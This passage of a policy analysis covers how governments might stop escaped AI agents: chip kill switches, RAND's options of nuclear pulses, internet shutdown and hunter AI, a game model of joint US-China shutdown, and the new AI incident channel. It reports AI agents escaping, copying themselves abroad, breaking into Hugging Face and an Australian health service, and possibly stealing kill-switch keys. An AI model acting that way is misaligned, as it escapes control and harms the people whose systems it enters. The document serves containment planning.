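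Even the location check has opponents. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the check would give attackers another way into the systems that use the chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The bill was still before Congress in July. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill.

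China was suspicious before Congress had passed anything. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, citing American calls for tracking functions, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Installing it would be optional, so somebody sheltering an AI agent would presumably choose not to.

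A government that wanted to disable chips abroad could have them built in one of two ways. The chip could stop when it received a signed command, or it could stop unless it received a new signed licence every few weeks. The second design is harder to defeat by disconnecting the chip from the internet. It might also be easier to defend legally, because the government would only be withholding a licence, not sending a command into another country. The host country would probably see little difference, since either design could shut down a hospital's computers.

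Either design would work only on new chips. Millions of existing chips have no such switch, and neither do the chips Huawei makes in China. Buyers who feared the switch would have another reason to prefer Huawei's. A switch is also dangerous because anyone who stole the key could use it. A rogue agent skilled at breaking into computers could steal the key and use the switch against the data centres trying to stop it.

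### Three measures the United States might take alone

If an agent had spread too widely for targeted action, a government might consider measures that affect the whole world. RAND's most direct study of such measures, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), assumes that a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. Vermeer chose three measures because the United States might be able to take them quickly, on its own, and with global effect.

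The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulse can create a field of up to 50,000 volts per metre at the ground. That would put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long, possibly enough to destroy the small components connected to it. Buildings weaken the pulse, and metal walls without windows would cut the field by a factor of ten, leaving 50 volts across the same wire. Large data centres may well have that sort of protection. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how well a pulse would work without setting one off.

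It would also take many weapons. A bomb has to explode less than 100 kilometres up to produce a field near the maximum, and the field then exceeds 75% of the maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the Earth's land, or about 15 million square kilometres, the United States would need about 150 explosions. Covering China alone would take nearly 100. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because each one changes the atmosphere in a way that weakens the next.

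Other nuclear powers would see the United States firing nuclear weapons and crippling their infrastructure. Vermeer writes that without convincing communication beforehand, this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and they might respond in kind. The United States would therefore need other governments' trust during a crisis, even though this option seems to depend on them least. The electromagnetic pulses would also wreck power grids that people would need afterwards, while an AI with shielded machines or stored backups might recover. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable.

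Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people at first, but nobody controls enough of it to do it. One approach is to make the biggest network companies withdraw the routes that direct data. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, so Washington would have to control firms in many countries at the same time.

The United States has more power over the domain name system, which translates a web address into the number that computers use. Twelve organisations run the system's 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States and the other three in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. If all 12 shut down their servers, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. But the system exists mainly because people find numbers hard to remember, and an AI agent could keep its own list. It could then carry on while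 human responders struggled to reach one another.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough and even harder. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, smaller links and the private networks of large companies would remain. All three ways of shutting down the internet would at best contain the agent. Somebody would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the internet.

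The third measure is to fight the rogue AI with other AI, of which Vermeer describes two types. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the agent needs. "Hunter/killer" AI, which Gruetzemacher also discusses, would delete the agent, but might have to be as unconstrained as its target. Vermeer points out that a government could give these hunters whole data centres, while the agent would have to scrounge for hardware.

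An earlier attempt with a simpler program went badly. Welchia, a worm released in 2003, removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but its traffic disrupted networks, including Air Canada's. An AI tool sent to remove agents worldwide would also break into machines in every country it reached, and the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought police could not lawfully do that to even one foreign server. Vermeer calls such tools highly speculative but still considers them more likely to work than electromagnetic pulses or an internet shutdown.

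Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a single data centre, because they don't have global reach. They would do far less damage, and a government that knew where an agent was would normally try them first. To use them in another country, a government would need that country's help or would have to attack it. Vermeer therefore urges governments to plan and coordinate before a crisis, so that each can act quickly on its own territory.

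## Whether the United States and China would shut systems down together

Two governments can both want an AI system stopped and still leave it running, because each would lose something by switching off machines, each would prefer the other to go first, and neither could easily check what the other had done.

### How rivalry could prevent a shutdown

A country loses almost nothing by deleting one agent from one server. But if the agent is moving between large data centres, the government may have to turn off whole groups of data centres, stopping the research, businesses and military work that depend on them. The country that came back online last would fall behind. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that US laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's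 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who believes this will hesitate to switch off American models during a cyberattack, when a shutdown might be most urgent.

A government that receives a warning may also suspect a trick. A rival could ask it to turn off its largest data centres immediately because there is a real emergency, or just to get ahead. The sender could prove its case with evidence, but good evidence might reveal how it spies on the other country's networks. Trade disputes could add to this suspicion. The United States tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before President Trump met President Xi and discussed AI safety with him. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether a US warning about a dangerous Chinese model had more to do with trade than with safety.

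The government where the agent escaped may not want to admit it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing to other countries for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. An escaped AI agent would be similarly embarrassing, and describing it might expose a secret military project or a weakness that others could exploit. The government may also not know about the escape. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, so US officials could not have told Beijing during that time whose agents were involved.

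A government may believe the warning and still depend too heavily on the system to switch it off. When the Pentagon decided to remove Anthropic's products, it gave its staff 180 days, even though it was only changing suppliers. A hospital or an air force that had to stop using a model immediately would need a way to work without it. The country that has prepared least therefore has the strongest reason to delay, and its rival might mistake the delay for cheating.

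### A simple model of the decision

A game with invented numbers shows how these fears could combine. Countries A and B each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stop their AI systems or continue. If both stop, each gets 3 points. If only one stops, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. If both continue, each gets 2. Unless both stop, there is a chance *p* of a disaster that takes *L* points from each country, so each loses *pL* on average.

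| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0 − *pL*, B gets 4 − *pL* |
| **A continues** | A gets 4 − *pL*, B gets 0 − *pL* | A gets 2 − *pL*, B gets 2 − *pL* |

If A expects B to stop, it expects to get 3 by stopping and 4 − *pL* by continuing, so stopping is better only if *pL* is more than 1. If A expects B to continue, it expects to get −*pL* by stopping and 2 − *pL* by continuing, so continuing is better by 2, however bad the disaster would be. In this model, stopping alone gives up the benefits of the system without preventing the disaster.

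If *pL* is below 1, each country does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop would not be believable without a penalty for breaking it. If *pL* is above 1, each country wants to stop if the other does. This is an assurance game, in which neither country is tempted to cheat but each may be afraid of stopping alone. With *L* = 10, the threshold is a 10% chance of disaster.

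Even above the line, A should stop only if it is fairly sure that B will stop too. Let *q* be the chance that B stops. Compared with continuing, A gains *pL* − 1 by stopping if B also stops, and loses 2 if B continues. A should therefore stop if *q*(*pL* − 1) > 2(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > 2/(*pL* + 1). With *L* = 10, this gives the following results.

| Chance of disaster | How sure A must be that B will stop |
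|---|---|
| 5% | Certainty would not be enough |
| 10% | Even if certain, A gains nothing by stopping |
| 20% | More than 67% |
| 30% | More than 50% |
| 50% | More than 33% |
| 90% | More than 20% |

Strong evidence of danger can partly make up for weak assurance about the other side, and vice versa. Two governments that barely trust each other might still shut systems down together if the danger were obvious, but they would need a good way to check on each other if it were only moderate.

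### When the governments disagree about the danger

Suppose country A puts the chance of disaster at 30% and country B puts it at 5%. If A stops, B has an expected payoff of 3.5 from continuing and 3 from stopping, so B continues. A foresees this and continues too, because it expects −1 from continuing and −3 from stopping alone. If A is right about the danger, each country has an expected payoff of −1, when each would have had 3 if both stopped.

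A could try to change B's mind by sharing its evidence, or it could offer B something in return for stopping. B estimates that it would lose only 0.5 by stopping when A stops, so an offer worth slightly more than that, such as medical supplies or a promise not to exploit the pause commercially, would be enough to change B's decision. A would have to make the offer conditional on B stopping, and check that B had stopped.

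Both governments could privately agree about the danger and still keep their systems running. Suppose each puts the chance of disaster at 30% but thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other does too. If each needs to be more than 50% sure that the other will stop, both will continue, although both would have stopped if they had known what the other thought. A joint technical assessment would help here in a way that two secret ones reaching the same conclusion would not.

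The model leaves out a country's own interest in removing an escaped agent. If stopping its own copies of the agent spared A a loss of more than 2, A would stop them regardless of what B did. An agent attacking Chinese banks from Chinese servers would probably cause a loss that large, and China would delete it without any assurance from the United States. The fear of stopping alone matters more when a shutdown would take down valuable systems, such as large groups of data centres or every copy of a model that both armies use.

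Real governments can also move in stages. Each could turn off a tenth of its data centres, check that the other had done the same, and then continue, so that neither risked much by going first. This is a sensible way to wind down a model that its operators still control, but it works poorly against an agent that can move to the data centres still running.

### Not knowing who is attacking

Robot Insurgency, published by RAND in October 2025, describes four exercises on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants playing US security advisers disagreed about who was responsible for the attack. How they wanted to respond to other countries, and what they wanted those countries to do, depended on whom they held responsible.

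US advisers would struggle over what to tell China, because details that would help the Chinese police catch an escaped AI agent would also help a hostile Chinese government aim its next attack. If the agents had escaped from a US company, the US government would have to decide whether to admit it while Chinese hospitals were also failing. The advisers would want to know who was responsible before they called China, but the records they would need to find out might be there.

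One solution is to start with a message that reveals little. Washington could tell Beijing that it was under attack, that it had not decided who was to blame, and that some of the traffic came from ten addresses in China. A quick and useful reply would be some evidence that China was not behind the attack, though a clever attacker might also send one.

The exercises show how people in the American roles may think. They are weaker evidence about China, because Chinese leaders facing the same attack would have their own suspicions and their own secrets to protect.

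A less dramatic case has already occurred. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to a company disclosure reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. Australia is a US ally and could take the explanation at face value. A Chinese ministry that found an American model in its files would have good reason to suspect spying, even if told it was only a test, since a spy would say the same.

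### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments have discussed such dangers only occasionally. President Biden and President Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their experts should meet, and the experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". The delegations were not well matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials.

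On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had agreed on a limit to the use of AI. It was a statement of principle with no inspections, and neither army had to give up anything it was known to want. It would also do little to stop a rogue agent, which would act without permission. But if both governments keep to it, an AI system's mistake about who was attacking could not by itself start a nuclear war, and people would have at least some time to call each other.

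Official talks then stopped. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called the gap of more than two years remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents had involved the most advanced systems.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced the agreement on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not formally announced it, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it to the press, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two governments also described the wider summit differently. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations found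 that the Americans advertised deals while the Chinese advertised a doctrine, and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity may be harmless in a statement about friendship between countries, but it would be dangerous in an instruction about when to shut down a data centre.

The first session took place in the United States in September, as part of a regular round of trade talks. On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used these meetings to press for an incident channel. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September both governments published what they had agreed.

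### The American and Chinese texts

The Chinese and American versions of the AI agreement are each a few sentences long and mostly the same in substance. The table takes the wording of the Chinese version from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) and that of the American version from a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

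| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of AI | Risks and benefits of SI |
| Next exchange | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | AI incidents | SI incidents |

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of AI, but the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI". Trump prefers the new term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, so in American documents it seems to mean AI in general, not only the superhuman kind that researchers call superintelligence. If so, the two texts cover the same incidents. But an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that a mediocre agent running uncontrolled in a power company's network did not count as "super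 intelligence".

The difference between "in" and "by" November looks trivial, though it later made it harder to tell whether the governments had kept their promise.

Neither text mentions shutting anything down. Neither defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or names the office that would send or receive the message. Berkowitz pointed out at the time that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

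The Chinese ministry added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because an army that thinks it is under attack will probably call the other army first. The Associated Press said the one-page Chinese statement gave few details (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026).

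### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan at a gala in New York on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, and the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them. China's public summary did not list pre-release assessment or human control. As of 17 November, with two weeks of the month left, the governments had not announced a date for the next exchange.

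Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Asked what that meant, he said they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for closer contact and coordination to prevent risks from AI and keep it under human control at all times, as Xinhua reported in *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

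The next day Bessent said, more specifically, that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If Beijing understands the agreement in the same way, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. The difference matters because armies already use automated defences that fire faster than a person can react. Xi's remark about human control, as Xinhua reported it, was much more general.

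The promised November exchange took place if the Shenzhen summit counts as one. The Korea Times had taken "by November" to mean the summit itself, but the Associated Press had expected a separate dialogue on AI, and neither government appears to have announced one. The presidents are not known to have agreed in their conversation on the threshold for an alert, who would staff the channel, or what a government must do after receiving a warning. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

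Edelman said on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Two governments that have mutual interests but not mutual trust may well agree to set up a telephone line long before they can agree on when to use it, so slow progress does not prove bad faith.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

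The United States and China already have emergency lines between their armed forces, but the Chinese side has often failed to answer. On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged US plane landed on the island without permission. For hours the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls.

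In 2008 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct telephone link between their defence ministries, but it has not reliably put them in contact. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when the United States had used such hotlines, they had rung for hours in an empty room. On 4 February 2023 a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but China refused.

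Faulty equipment did not cause these failures. Chinese officers may have had no authority to speak until the leadership had decided what to say. Beijing has also withdrawn military contact when angry. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two countries did not agree to resume them until November 2023. Some Chinese strategists also worry that a reliable hotline would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast, because it could always call afterwards.

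Some calls have succeeded. In October 2020 the top US general, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because US intelligence suggested that China feared an attack. Milley told Li that none was coming. They spoke again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. These calls took place because somebody had noticed a misunderstanding before any fighting began, and because the two generals already knew each other.

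The hotline between Washington and Moscow has a better record. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked a US Navy ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, so that it would not mistake them for the start of an American intervention. The two countries later added nuclear risk reduction centres, which are staffed day and night and handle routine messages such as notices of missile tests. Staff who exchange routine messages every week will at least know how the system works when an urgent one arrives.

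Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. A channel for reporting AI incidents would be easier to test than a nuclear one, because small AI incidents are common. The governments could practise by reporting failed break-ins and misbehaving test agents, since neither would lose much by being honest about them.

An unanswered call would matter more in an AI emergency than it did in 2001, because an AI system could spread while diplomats waited, whereas the plane on Hainan stayed where it was. In a test against easy targets, Palisade's agent copied itself into three more countries in less time than a hotline call can go unanswered.

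### What the incident channel could do in a shutdown

If somebody answers, the channel could keep a shutdown from turning into a conflict. The United States could tell China that it was about to disconnect a group of data centres and that the sudden silence was not a preparation for war. It could also send the addresses of suspected copies and ask the Chinese police to check them. These messages are short and useful even between governments that dislike each other.

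A government will be more believable when it warns that its own model has escaped than when it says its rival's best model is dangerous, because the admission is embarrassing and the accusation might benefit it a lot. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. This may leave some incidents unreported. If an American company lost control of an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen, both governments could say that the other should report it. And if US officials noticed an escaped Chinese agent before Beijing did, it is unclear whether they should report it through the channel.

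In the model's terms, a warning with good evidence can bring the two sides' estimates of *p* closer together. The channel provides much less evidence about *q*, the chance that the other side will stop, because either side can easily say over the telephone that it has shut down its copies, and the listener can't see the machines. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. That would help officials understand an alert, but a joint shutdown would also need a way to confirm that it had happened.

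The channel also gives no one authority over the people who would carry out a shutdown. An official in Beijing who receives a message from Washington has to find the right ministry, which has to find the right company, which has to find the right server. The official may have no authority to order a shutdown, or may need approval from someone who can't be reached right away. The governments could settle most of this in advance with little effort by naming duty officers, authorizing them to isolate a single server, and deciding who can approve anything larger. Christopher LaRoche, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that EconoTimes cites, argues that the two countries still have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. Without them, the governments could end up arguing about what an alert meant while the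 agent was still spreading.

The choice of negotiators is another weakness. Bessent runs the Treasury, and the September session was part of the trade talks. This put the subject before senior officials who meet often, which may be why the channel exists, but it also ties the channel to disputes over tariffs, chips and rare earths. If either government walked out of the trade talks, as China walked out of military talks in 2022, it might also stop answering the AI line. A channel with its own staff, run by people whose job is responding to cyberattacks, would be more likely to survive the next dispute.
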